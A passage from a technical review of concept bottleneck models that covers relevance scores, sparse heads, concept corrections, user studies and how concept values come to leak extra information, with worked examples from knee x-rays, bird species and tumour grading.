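
s = b + Σⱼ fⱼ(ĉⱼ)

Bénard and colleagues build heads of this kind from decision trees. The curves they found were often nearly flat at low and high concept scores and steep in between, where the concept becomes recognisable, a shape that a straight line fits poorly. A user can read each fⱼ(ĉⱼ) as a contribution and plot fⱼ to see how that contribution changes with the concept score.

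A multi-layer head, such as the three-layer one in Koh and colleagues' knee model, can also combine concepts with each other. Suppose such a head has learned that a bone spur matters only when the joint space is narrow, and computes the score 4ĉ₁ĉ₂, where ĉ₁ is the predicted value for the bone spur and ĉ₂ is the one for the narrowing. If these values are 0.9 and 0.6, the score is 2.16. Setting either concept to zero removes the whole score, so if relevance is measured by that drop, the two relevances add up to 4.32, twice the score. If relevance is measured by the gradient instead, it is 2.4 for the bone spur and 3.6 for the narrowing, so the narrowing looks more important.

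With Integrated Gradients, the scores again add up to the change in the head's output between a reference point and the actual concept values. The method moves all the concept values in a straight line from the reference to their actual values, averages each concept's gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the concept's total change. Starting from zero, it gives each concept 1.08 in this example. For a linear head, the score is wⱼ(ĉⱼ − rⱼ), the same as the formula above. For other heads, the method needs a series of gradient calculations, and the scores still depend on the chosen reference.

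The extra computation is modest because only the small head has to run again, not the layers that process the image. A more serious problem is that the score no longer divides among the concepts in one obvious way. A developer might prefer a linear head for this reason, but Parisini and colleagues found that, in seven of nine classes of model with a linear head, leakage was higher when the answer wasn't a linear function of the concepts than when it was. Giving the concept loss a high weight generally did not compensate. A linear head can therefore make the concept values less trustworthy, even though it makes their contributions easier to read.

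### Testing the scores on bird models

One way to test relevance scores is to compare them with those of a head that works from the true concepts. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) did this on the bird data in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, using Integrated Gradients to calculate how much each concept mattered to the prediction. They measured agreement with R², the share of variation in one set of scores that the other accounts for. A value of 1 means complete agreement.

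| Scores compared | R² |
|---|---|
| Sequential model and true-concept head | 0.47 |
| Joint model and true-concept head | 0.24 |
| Sequential model and joint model | 0.07 |

Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that the models use the predicted concepts as proxies for information about the species, not as intended. The lower figure for joint training fits this conclusion, because only joint training lets the answer loss change the concept values.

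Other causes could also lower R². Many of the 112 concepts are correlated, so two heads can make nearly the same predictions with different weights. The true-concept head takes zeros and ones, while sequential and joint models in Koh and colleagues' design pass logits to the head, which changes the scale and the meaning of zero. Comparing two true-concept heads trained from different random starting points would show how much disagreement to expect without leakage, but the paper does not include this comparison. The results still show that models trained on the same photographs and labels would give a user substantially different explanations.

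Another problem is that an explanation can involve many concepts. For one Baltimore oriole, Furby and colleagues found that 38 concepts contributed to the independent model's answer. The top three were white upperparts (6.04%), yellow as the main colour (5.83%) and a multi-coloured tail (5.39%). Together these account for about 17% of the relevance, so showing only these three would leave out most of what determined the score.

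### Sparse heads

Developers shorten such lists by training sparse heads, in which most weights are zero. A common measure of sparsity is the average number of non-zero weights per class, and Bénard and colleagues cite a recommendation to keep this number at around five. De Santis and colleagues propose a measure for individual predictions, the Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC). It counts the concepts needed to cover a given share, usually 95%, of the total contribution for each image and class, ignoring signs, and averages these counts over all images and classes.

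This count also depends on the reference point. In the knee example, the contributions measured from zero are 1.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two cover only 91% of the total, so the NCC is three. Measured from the averages, the sizes are 1.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The first two then cover 96%, so the NCC is two.

Sparse heads can still be accurate. With an NCC of five, De Santis and colleagues' model identified 73.70% of birds, compared with 76.67% for the standard network it was built from. (They use sequential training, and a large language model names and labels the concepts.)

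But a short list of concepts can be meaningless. De Santis and colleagues tested an existing method that labels each concept only in images of the classes to which a language model has assigned it. When they replaced its concepts with random words, the model needed an NCC of only about 1.5 to be nearly as accurate as a standard network. A concept labelled only in images of one species is little more than another name for that species. When they labelled concepts in all images regardless of class, real concepts did better than random words in the sparsest models. For their own method, this advantage had largely disappeared by an NCC of ten.

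Bénard and colleagues tested whether sparse heads choose the right concepts. They made decoys by mixing the scores of real concepts with noise, added them to the concept list, and trained heads with an average of five or ten concepts per class. The table gives the percentage of selected concepts that were decoys.

| Dataset | Linear, 5 concepts | Additive curves, 5 concepts | Linear, 10 concepts | Additive curves, 10 concepts |
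|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (2 classes) | 78 | 0 | 86 | 6 |
| xView (3 classes) | 59 | 0 | 57 | 1.7 |
| EuroSAT (10 classes) | 50 | 0 | 53 | 0.7 |
| RESISC (45 classes) | 42 | 3.5 | 48 | 11 |
| CUB birds (200 classes) | 72 | 24 | 74 | 33 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 72 | 3.8 | 69 | 15 |

They argue that this happens because a linear head cannot represent the true relation between concepts and answer, so it combines correlated concepts whose errors cancel out. The problem also appeared without decoys. On everyday images, a linear head with about ten concepts per class counted "horse's foot", "feline" and "mammal" in favour of "frog". On satellite images, "streetlights and road signs" made "sea and lake" more probable.

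The curved heads were also more accurate in most of the sparsest comparisons. With five concepts per class on ImageNet, they reached 60.5%, compared with 41.2% for linear heads. On the CUB bird dataset, which has only about 30 training images per species, the linear head was more accurate, at 44.1% compared with 40.4%. Because the concept scores came from CLIP, the decoy rates may be different in networks trained jointly on concept labels, though those networks also have correlated concepts.

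A more common test removes concepts and checks the effect on the answer. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ranks the concepts by contribution, either keeps only the top few or removes them, and compares the accuracy with what results from using randomly chosen concepts instead. It concludes that a small group of concepts carries most of the evidence for each decision. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran a similar test on their networks by setting weights to zero and measuring the drop in the predicted probability.

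When contributions add up to the score, removing the largest one always lowers the score the most. Removal tests can show how concentrated the evidence is and can catch errors in an approximate method such as LIME. They can't show whether the concept names are correct, because shuffling the names would not change the results.

### What a contribution is evidence for

Readers can take the relevance score "Bone spur: +1.8" as a claim about the outcome head, the x-ray or the disease, and each claim needs different evidence.

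A relevance score describes the outcome head exactly. A score of 1.8 for bone spurs means that the actual bone spur value raises the head's output by 1.8 compared with a value of zero. Madsen and colleagues call a relevance score causally faithful if it concerns a quantity the model uses, correctly predicts the effect of changing that quantity, and covers only the kinds of changes that appeared in training. Scores from a linear head automatically meet the first two conditions, but whether they meet the third depends on the reference point. If every training x-ray had a joint space narrowing value of at least 0.2, a comparison with zero uses a value the head never received in training.

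Reading the score as a statement about the x-ray also means assuming that the concept value tracks only bone spurs. Madsen and colleagues treat this as a separate condition, semantic faithfulness. Their example is a "sports" unit that also carries information about gender. Its contribution correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the unit, but the name "sports" describes only part of what the unit represents. Similarly, in Feedzai's fraud network, "suspicious customer" could contribute heavily to a decision even though its score ranked payments worse than chance by the analysts' standards.

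Tapli and colleagues show how far names and contributions can come apart. In many recent models, a linear layer W_c turns image features z into concept scores, and a linear head W_f turns those into class scores:

s = W_f(W_c z) = (W_f W_c)z

The two layers amount to a single linear classifier, and with enough concepts, the head can reproduce that classifier for almost any W_c. When Tapli and colleagues used random strings of letters or terms from Roman law as concepts, the models still classified over 85% of images correctly on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Each prediction came with contributions that summed exactly to the score.

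Madsen and colleagues checked the concept names in Steerling-8B by having a language model rate how well the tokens that each labelled concept promotes most match its description. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

The outcome head doesn't show what causes the disease. In Koh and colleagues' example, swelling can have a large weight without being a cause. A concept's weight also depends on which other concepts the developers labelled. If they left out sclerosis, and knees with sclerosis usually had bone spurs too, training would tend to give bone spurs a larger weight to compensate. The same patient's bone spur would then get a higher relevance score, although her knee had not changed.

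## Testing the model by correcting its concepts

A more direct way to test whether a prediction depends on a concept is to change the concept's value and run the outcome head again. This works for any head, including one whose score can't be split cleanly into a contribution from each concept. In most experiments, researchers substitute the true value and measure how much the final predictions improve.

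### How a correction works

Suppose the knee model predicts almost no bone spur where a radiologist recorded a large one. The program replaces the prediction with the radiologist's value, on the standardised scale used in training, and recomputes the grade from it and the other nine predicted values. Koh and colleagues chose which concepts to correct first by correcting each one separately on validation data and ranking them by how much this improved the predicted grades. They used the same order for every x-ray.

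When the head takes yes/no concepts as logits, a concept's true value of 0 or 1 has to be converted to a logit, but the logits for probabilities of 0 and 1 are infinite. Koh and colleagues therefore set the logit to the 95th percentile of that concept's logits in the training data if the concept is present, and to the 5th percentile if it is absent. If these percentiles are 3 and −6 for "black wings", correcting the concept to "present" sets its logit to 3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95.

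This rule can fail for rare concepts. The rarest bird concepts are present in as few as ten of the 200 species, or about 5% of the photographs. For such a concept, the 95th percentile falls roughly on the border between photographs with and without it. Correcting the concept to present may then give it a logit that still indicates absence.

Koh and colleagues also corrected related bird concepts as a group, since a person asked about wing colour would name the colour rather than answer a yes/no question about each possible colour. They corrected the groups in random order.

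### What a correction can show

If changing a concept value changes the prediction, the prediction depends on that value. If replacing predicted concept values with the true ones makes the predictions more accurate on average, the head also uses the concepts in roughly the right way.

Corrections are less informative about what the predicted values meant, because a correction removes the predicted value along with anything that had leaked into it. Once every concept in a chain has been corrected, the prediction is f(c) instead of f(g(x)) and no longer depends on the image. Full correction therefore tests only the outcome head, using true concept labels. Two models with the same head would get the same result even if one had a far worse concept predictor.

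Leakage can show up when an accurate correction makes the final prediction worse. In the earlier example of two knees without bone spurs, the severely arthritic knee had a bone spur logit of −1.45 and the other had −5, and the head used this gap to grade them correctly. If a radiologist confirms that the arthritic knee has no spur and the program sets its logit to −5, the predicted probability of severe arthritis drops from 0.97 to 0.03, because the correction removes the gap the head relied on.

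Parisini and colleagues trained two models of simple 3D shapes that were equally accurate before correction. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the model with λ = 0.1 still got every answer right, but the one with λ = 0.01 got only about a third right. The second model's concept values fell on the correct side of 0.5, but its head relied on finer differences between them.

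### The 2020 results

Correcting two of the ten knee concepts lowered the typical grade error of Koh and colleagues' models from above 0.4 to about 0.3, except for the joint model with λ = 0.01, whose error rose slightly.

With all ten concepts corrected, the independent model made the smallest errors, although it had been slightly worse than the sequential and joint models before any correction. Koh and colleagues attribute this to the heads' training data. The independent head was trained on true concept values, which the corrections restore, but the other two heads generally receive corrected values distributed differently from those they were trained on. For example, a sequential head that has learned to give little weight to an unreliable sclerosis value will still do so after a radiologist corrects it.

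Corrections also worked best on the independent model in the bird task, and Koh and colleagues suspected that the percentile rule was partly responsible. In their joint model whose head takes probabilities, a correction sets the concept's value to 0 or 1. That model responded better to corrections but misidentified more birds without them. A developer has to choose between better predictions when nobody intervenes and better use of an expert's help.

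The researchers could not explain another result. When they replaced the three-layer head of the knee model with a single linear layer, accuracy before correction was similar, but corrections helped less. Leakage may contribute in the joint model, since Parisini and colleagues later found more of it when a linear head could not represent the true relation between concepts and answer. But corrections also helped less in the independent model, whose head never learns from predicted values. A simpler possibility is that severity isn't a weighted sum of the ten findings, and that the linear head's poor fit became apparent only when corrections removed the errors in the predicted concepts.

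The size of these gains depends on labels that no user could supply. Corrections to the bird concepts came from species-level labels, which together determine the species, so each correction revealed part of the answer. Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic because the test assumes that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species look alike. For the knee x-rays, a corrected value above zero for bone spurs or sclerosis reveals that the patient reached grade 2 at some visit, because these labels were set to zero for patients who never did. A radiologist could not always tell this from one x-ray.

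### The percentile rule and Bayes' rule

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* objects to the way researchers correct logits. To predict the answer given that a concept is present, one needs to know which logits z go with its presence. The model provides only the reverse, the probability σ(z) that the concept is present given the logit. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(z | present) = σ(z)·p(z) / p(present)

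Here p(z) describes how often each logit occurs. Inverting the sigmoid function does not use p(z) and gives an infinite logit. The percentile rule replaces the infinite logit with a finite one, but still assigns the same logit to every case in which the concept is present.

Suppose the logits for "black wings" take only three values:

| Logit | Share of all photographs | Probability of black wings | Share of photographs with black wings |
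|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 50% | 0.02 | 2% |
| 1 | 30% | 0.73 | 52% |
| 4 | 20% | 0.98 | 46% |

By Bayes' rule, just over half of the photographs with black wings have a logit of 1, and the average logit across all photographs with black wings is about 2.3. The percentile rule always sets the logit to 4, so with a linear head the corrected concept contributes nearly twice as much to the output as black wings do on average.

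The deeper problem is that a concept's label doesn't determine its logit. Two photographs of black wings can have different logits because the network has also encoded other information, such as the overall look of the species, so the label "present" doesn't specify which logit to restore. The paper addresses this with the Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model, which is trained to keep each logit close to a fixed value for each label.

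How much the objection matters depends on the question. The percentile rule gives an exact answer to what this head would predict if the logit were 4. But there is no exact answer to what the model would predict given that the wings are black, unless the logit carries only information about wing colour. The objection doesn't apply to a head that takes hard values, because the correction is then one of the two values the head already receives as input.

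In the paper's experiments, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the errors of ordinary concept bottleneck models. The paper attributes this to leaked information, though the percentile rule could also have contributed. On a dataset of animal photographs, where little information had leaked in any of the models, they all responded almost identically to corrections.

### Good responses from models with leakage

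Parisini and colleagues treat a poor response to corrections as sure evidence of leakage in an ordinary chain. This is slightly too strong, because a poor response can also come from the percentile rule's effect on rare concepts or from a linear head that fits poorly. Their score S_int allows for poorly fitting heads by comparing the corrected model with a head trained on the true concepts. They also warn that a good response doesn't rule out leakage.

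For instance, a multi-layer head could treat very low and very high logits simply as "absent" and "present", and infer the severity of the disease from the values in between. It would handle every correction perfectly but still use the leaked information whenever nobody intervened. Training with random interventions encourages this, because the head learns from both true and predicted concept values.

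Correcting a concept can also improve a concept embedding model's prediction because of how its vectors were trained. Random interventions train only the vector that matches the true label, so that vector can come to hold more information about the species than the other one. If a user later corrects "white wings" from absent to present, the head receives the vector with more information, and the prediction may improve even if the wings themselves have little effect on the head's output.

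Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage. They found it in embedding models trained on the bird photographs and on an artificial table of numbers, but not in those trained on two sets of artificial images or on skin lesions. It was stronger when both the concept weight and the probability of random interventions were high. Other embedding models leaked heavily but still responded as well as possible to full correction, because both of their vectors contained information about the answer.

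A model with little leakage can also improve slowly when its concepts are corrected. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested models with hard concept values, which leave little room for leakage. These models started out far less accurate than the paper's own models and improved much more slowly over the first few corrections. They caught up only when most concepts had been corrected. Someone who judged leakage by the early gains would have ranked them among the worst.

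Controls can make the test more informative. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) enters both true and deliberately wrong concept values, on the reasoning that a model that really uses its concepts should gain accuracy from the true values and lose it from the wrong ones. The paper calls the result "responsiveness" and cautions that it does not directly measure leakage.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* tests whether the accuracy gained by correcting concepts depends on each unit matching its concept name. It moderately raises the values of the concepts labelled as present in each image, which increased accuracy from 81.74% to 87.06% on ImageNet and from 76.46% to 83.16% on birds. For comparison, it shuffles which labels go with which units but raises the same number of values per image. It concludes that the gain does depend on the match between names and units. But a unit can match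 its name and also carry other information. Even with the right labels, the edits changed 9.92% of the bird predictions that had been correct.

### Corrections by people

All the experiments above took their corrections from labels. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, simulated users who are unsure and enter a probability instead of a firm yes or no. In tests on chest x-rays and handwritten digits, corrections helped much less as the uncertainty grew. Training on uncertain concept labels made the models more robust, but too much uncertainty was harmful.

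In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that users know when to step in and are always right. Their model has an extra output meaning "ask a human" for each concept and for the final answer. Training rewards the model for asking when the human tends to be right, and subtracts a fixed penalty for each request. They tested it with simulated experts who were right 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. When the penalty was almost zero, the model left every final answer to the human.

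Studies with people have found smaller benefits than the simulations. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with the help of a model that was right on seven of them. They could change 22 concepts with sliders. Seven participants did so, making 93 changes, 14 of which altered the model's diagnosis. The changes often made the concept values more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's diagnoses. Participants who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time and those who didn't 78.0%, which is not a meaningful difference in so small a group.

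Furby and colleagues also had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with advice from a model. Of the 52 who could change concepts, 23 did. The researchers classified only 83 of their 243 changes as attempts to correct an error, and the rest as adjustments by people who were unsure or wanted to see how the model would react. Changes tended to make an accurate model's advice worse, while a model that misread some of the cards did as well as before or better. Simulations leave out this kind of exploration, although one purpose of an explanation is to help people find out how a model reacts.

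A much larger experiment tested when corrections help. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) analysed the decisions of 705 people. One group sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". The other distinguished two sparrow species by features such as a striped chest. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. The model used only six concepts per task, and its concept predictor and final predictor were trained independently. For the birds, the researchers chose photographs in which every concept was visible and checked the labels by hand.

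| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no help | 76% | 73% |
| Accuracy with the model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Accuracy with the answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Accuracy with the answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |
| How often people changed a wrong concept | 22% | 33% |
| How often people changed a right concept | 9% | 5% |

People changed wrong concepts more often than right ones, as intended, but they left most of the wrong ones alone. Simulations that correct every concept therefore describe a situation that rarely occurs. The differences between the three kinds of help were not statistically significant.

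About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raises accuracy with editable concepts on the sparrow task to 86%, significantly higher than with the model's answer alone. People who chose to edit may have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, because the same exclusion made no difference on the email task. They conclude that corrections are most useful when people find the task hard and can easily see whether a concept is present. In both tasks, people who edited concepts rated the model's ability relative to a human novice lower than people who saw only its answers did.

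## How concept values come to carry other information

Leakage arises because a soft concept value can hold more information than its label, the extra information can make the final predictions more accurate, and the concept loss doesn't prevent the model from encoding it.

### Room, reward and cost

The label "curved beak" is either present or absent, but a joint model predicts it as a probability. Concept accuracy counts every probability below 0.5 as "absent", while the outcome head receives the exact number and can respond differently to 0.02 and 0.05. Margeloiu and colleagues see this mismatch between a continuous value and a yes/no or graded label as the likely reason that joint models pick up extra information about the answer.

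Suppose that training raises the value of an absent concept from 0.02 to 0.05 in images with one answer and leaves it at 0.02 in images with the other. The head can use this difference to raise the probability it gives the correct answer from 0.5 to 0.9. In the images with the raised value, the concept loss rises by 0.03, from 0.020 to 0.051, and the answer loss falls by 0.59. The change lowers the joint loss even at λ = 1, and at λ = 0.01 the weighted concept loss barely increases. Gradient descent arrives at such a code by lowering the total loss, without anyone designing it, as in the earlier example of two knees without bone spurs.

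### Sufficient but not minimal

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* states the problem in terms of mutual information. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B, and is zero if the two are unrelated. Let X be the input, Cⱼ the label of concept j, and Zⱼ the model's value for that concept. Because the network computes Zⱼ from X alone, the information in the value has two parts:

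I(Zⱼ; X) = I(Zⱼ; Cⱼ) + I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ)

The information a concept value carries about the input has two parts. The first is about the concept, and the second is whatever else the value reveals about the input once the concept is known. A value is sufficient if it keeps everything the input reveals about the concept, and minimal if the second part is zero. The concept loss pushes each value towards sufficiency, but no term in the joint loss pushes it towards minimality. According to the paper, a value could in the worst case encode the whole input and still meet the training objective for its concept.

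That worst case requires a flexible representation, such as a vector that a further network decodes. An ordinary chain with a sigmoid function is more restricted, because the concept loss is lowest when the value equals the concept's true probability given the image. But even this ideal value carries information beyond whether the concept is present. If a clearly visible beak gets 0.99 and a half-hidden one 0.6, the value also reflects which way the bird was facing, and the head can use that if some species usually turn away from the camera.

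A narrower definition counts only extra information that helps to predict the answer. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, write it as

I(y; ĉ | c)

which is the information about the answer y that the predicted concepts ĉ add to the true concepts c. Since the network computes ĉ from x, this quantity cannot exceed I(y; x | c), the information about the answer that the image contains beyond the true concepts. If the true concepts fully determine the answer, both are zero.

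A single value can still be misleading in that case. In Parisini and colleagues' two-concept data, described earlier, the concepts fully determined the answer, but the values for concept 1 also contained information about concept 2. Parisini and colleagues therefore distinguish concepts-task leakage, which is extra information about the answer, from interconcept leakage, which is extra information about other concepts.

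Some extra information remains in the concept values even when it is useless for the task. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* tests models on naming the shape of an object in computer-generated scenes. The scene's orientation is irrelevant to the shape, but the concept layer of an ordinary concept bottleneck model still removed about 21% of the uncertainty about orientation, beyond what the true concepts explained. The internal features of a standard network removed 43%.

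### Knee models with a single concept

To measure how much joint models depend on such extra information, Margeloiu and colleagues trained knee models with only one of the ten concepts in the concept layer. They compared each model with a head that received the true value of the same concept. For joint training, they kept Koh and colleagues' weight of λ = 1. The table gives root mean square errors in the predicted grade.

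| Model | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Head given the true concepts | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

A single finding is not enough to grade a knee well (last row). Yet joint models with one concept did almost as well as the joint model with ten, and the best of them matched the error of 0.44 that Koh and colleagues measured for a standard network. That model used one of the two concepts whose true values predicted the grade worst, with an error of 0.80. Its concept unit was labeled as one finding but probably estimated overall severity.

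With all ten concepts, the order reverses, and the head given the true concepts is far more accurate than any trained model. Mistakes in predicting the concepts now reduce accuracy more than the extra information raises it. A model must be using something besides the concepts if it beats the true-concept head, but it may be doing so even if it does worse.

Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that training gives sequential and independent models no incentive to learn the answer in the concept layer, and that these models perform about as well as the true-concept head. Their results suggest a small exception for the sequential model, which had a lower error than the true-concept head for nine of the ten concepts, by as much as 0.09, and tied on the tenth. Results varied by less than 0.01 between training runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

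### Leakage without joint training

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, used an extreme case to show that leakage does not require joint training. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so both concepts were absent from every image and their true values allowed only guessing, which is right 50% of the time. With sequential training, the concept predictor was trained without the odd/even labels, yet the head was still right 69% of the time.

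The probability for a concept such as "is a 4" can carry other information because it depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Among digits other than 4, those that look more like a 4 get slightly higher probabilities, though still close to zero. The values for "is a 4" and "is a 5" had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with the first principal component of the images, the direction in which they vary most. That component alone was enough to tell odd from even with 86% accuracy.

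Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the test with the digits 3 and 4. Soft values gave 67.3% accuracy and hard values 50.5%. When the researchers put the missing digits back, soft values gave 64.2% and hard values 59.6%. The hard result is about what the two concepts allow, since knowing two digits out of ten and guessing the rest gives 60%.

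Lockhart and colleagues also built a simpler example from points in four clusters, which shows the geometry. Suppose the concept predictor uses a point's height as its logit:

| Height of cluster | Concept | Answer | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Present | Yes | 0.88 |
| 1 | Present | No | 0.73 |
| −1 | Absent | Yes | 0.27 |
| −2 | Absent | No | 0.12 |

The concept does not help predict the answer, because the answer is yes for half of the points with the concept and half of those without it. But each cluster has its own soft value, so a flexible head can learn which answer goes with each value. In the experiment, accuracy was 85.6% with soft values and 49.5% with hard values.

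Lockhart and colleagues conclude that rounding prevents leakage completely, and Parisini and colleagues treat independently trained models with hard values as leak-free. Makonnen and colleagues think hard values still leak, but less. A rounded value can carry extra information through its mistakes, for example if the network wrongly predicts a bone spur mainly in severe cases. One hard value holds at most one bit, but 112 of them can hold 112 bits, and identifying one of 200 species takes fewer than eight bits.

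Measurements on bird photographs suggest that concept values do carry other information. Saralajew and colleagues trained a joint model on the original annotations of each photograph, then fitted a new linear classifier to its concept values. The classifier identified 57.2% of the birds from the soft values and 52.1% from the rounded ones. Both figures are well above the 37.5% mentioned earlier for classifiers given the annotations. The network may sometimes recognise a feature that the annotator missed, which would account for part of the difference, but most of the difference remains after rounding.

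Another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues used concepts with no meaning. They drew random planes through the space of pixel values and defined each concept by which side of a plane an image falls on. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
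| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The gain from soft values grows with the number of concepts, since each value preserves a little more information about the image. The high accuracy with hard values isn't leakage under Makonnen and colleagues' definition, because the true labels of these concepts contain the information. But it means accurate answers are weak evidence for meaningful concepts, as Tapli and colleagues found with terms from Roman law.

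### A missing concept

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested what happens when the developer leaves out a concept the task needs. They generated three independent numbers for each example and computed seven input features from them. Each concept was whether one of the numbers was positive, and the answer was yes if at least two of the numbers were positive.

A head that receives only the first two concepts can determine the answer when they agree, which is half of the time. Otherwise, the answer depends on the third concept and the head can do no better than chance, so its accuracy is at most 75%. The highest possible AUC is 0.875, because a random "yes" example and a random "no" example are indistinguishable in a quarter of cases, and ranking those at random gets half of them wrong. A network trained on the two true labels achieved exactly these figures.

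A joint model with only those two concepts reached an AUC of 0.999. Its concept values did well on the usual test, predicting their own concepts with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98. But each also predicted the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75. The three concepts are unrelated in the data, so a value that carried information only about its own concept would score 0.5.

Adding a spare unlabelled unit, intended to represent the missing concept, did not reliably help. Over repeated runs, the unit predicted the third concept with an average AUC of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.4, which Mahinpei and colleagues interpret as a failure to align with the concept. The average somewhat understates what the unit learned, because an unlabelled unit can just as well represent a concept in reverse, and an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1. The two labelled values are clearer evidence,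 because they still predicted the third concept with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69, so the spare unit hadn't removed all of the extra information from them.

The mixing also made the first concept look more important than the other two in the trained head's weights, although all three count equally towards the answer. A developer who read those weights as a description of the task would have been wrong, even though the model was almost perfectly accurate.

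### What increases leakage

Incomplete concept sets are the most basic cause, because they leave useful information with no proper place in the concept layer. When Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts from five datasets, the accuracy of a head trained on the remaining true concepts fell from almost 100% to between 66% and 84%. Leakage increased in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and concept weight. On MPI3D, a set of object images, ordinary chains identified the shape almost perfectly from concepts that barely predict it. Parisini and colleagues advise developers to train several heads on the true concepts before building the full model. If even the most flexible head does badly and no further labels are available, they consider the task unsuitable for concept-based models.

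Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using leakage to find out what information the concepts lack. In their example, customers buy acidic grapefruit and small apples, so the concepts "grapefruit" and "apple" don't predict sales. If soft values for these concepts predict sales much better than hard ones, an expert can look for the reason and replace the concepts with "acidic grapefruit" and "small apple", which predict sales perfectly.

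The second cause is a low concept weight, which imposes only a small penalty when values move away from their labels. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero, at a minimum that differed between types of model. Saralajew and colleagues trained the same bird network with and without the answer loss. With it, a linear classifier could identify 55% of birds from the concept values, up from 43%, but concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

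Leakage also depends on how expressive the values are. In Parisini and colleagues' tests, models that passed logits to the head had a higher minimum leakage than models that passed probabilities, and raising λ reduced their leakage less. Concept embeddings can carry still more information. As λ rose in embedding models, leakage in the concept probabilities fell, but the vectors that the head receives contained more information about other concepts. In a small example by Mahinpei and colleagues, the true concepts allowed 74.5% accuracy. A sequential model reached 95.9% with unrestricted concept outputs and 89.5% when a sigmoid function limited them to values between 0 and 1.

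An outcome head that is too simple for the true relation can cause leakage even if the concept set is complete. Take the earlier case in which the answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the true values can express this, but a network can adjust the values until a sum works:

| Concepts present | Value 1 | Value 2 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | No |
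| Only the first | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.40 | Yes |
| Only the second | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.40 | Yes |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | No |

A linear head with a threshold of 1.3 now gets every answer right, and every value is on the correct side of 0.5. But a value of 0.60 now means that both concepts are present, rather than expressing moderate confidence in one.

The last cause is correlation between concepts. If a white breast and white underparts nearly always occur together, a network can predict one from the other with little increase in concept loss, and each value comes to reflect both. Parisini and colleagues note that this redundancy can help a model give the right answer when it predicts one of the concepts badly. The species-level bird labels are an extreme case, since any feature that helps identify the species also helps predict all 112 concepts. When Saralajew and colleagues trained a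 network on these labels with no answer loss, a linear classifier identified 72.1% of the birds from the network's soft concept values and 72.6% from the rounded ones. Concept values can also carry information about uncorrelated concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues used three independent concepts, and even in the joint model that had labels for all of them, each value predicted the other two with AUCs of about 0.65.

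### A misleading tumour grade

Parisini and colleagues give an example of leakage that could mislead a doctor. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks under the microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the model's concepts covers that. If the biopsy data contain some trace of the spread, the model can learn to store it in the value for tumour grade.

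Suppose the value for "high grade" is 0.10 for low-grade tumours that have not spread and 0.35 for low-grade tumours that have, and the model recommends chemotherapy whenever the value is above 0.20. For a patient whose cancer has spread, the clinician sees 0.35 and a recommendation of chemotherapy. She takes this to mean that the tumour may be high-grade. She checks the slide, finds that the tumour is clearly low-grade, and sets the value to 0. The model then no longer recommends chemotherapy, because her correction, though accurate, removed its only information that the cancer had spread.

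### The case for allowing some leakage

Most researchers regard leakage as a defect to remove, but Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that this is impractical. Concept sets are rarely complete, so a model that uses only the named concepts will often be inaccurate, and people are unwilling to give up much accuracy for interpretability.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign under two conditions. The model must preserve information about the answer that the named concepts lack, and it must keep the information about each concept in the part of the representation that a correction changes. The tumour model fails the second condition, because correcting the grade also erases the information about metastases. A correction would leave that information intact if a separate unit held it.

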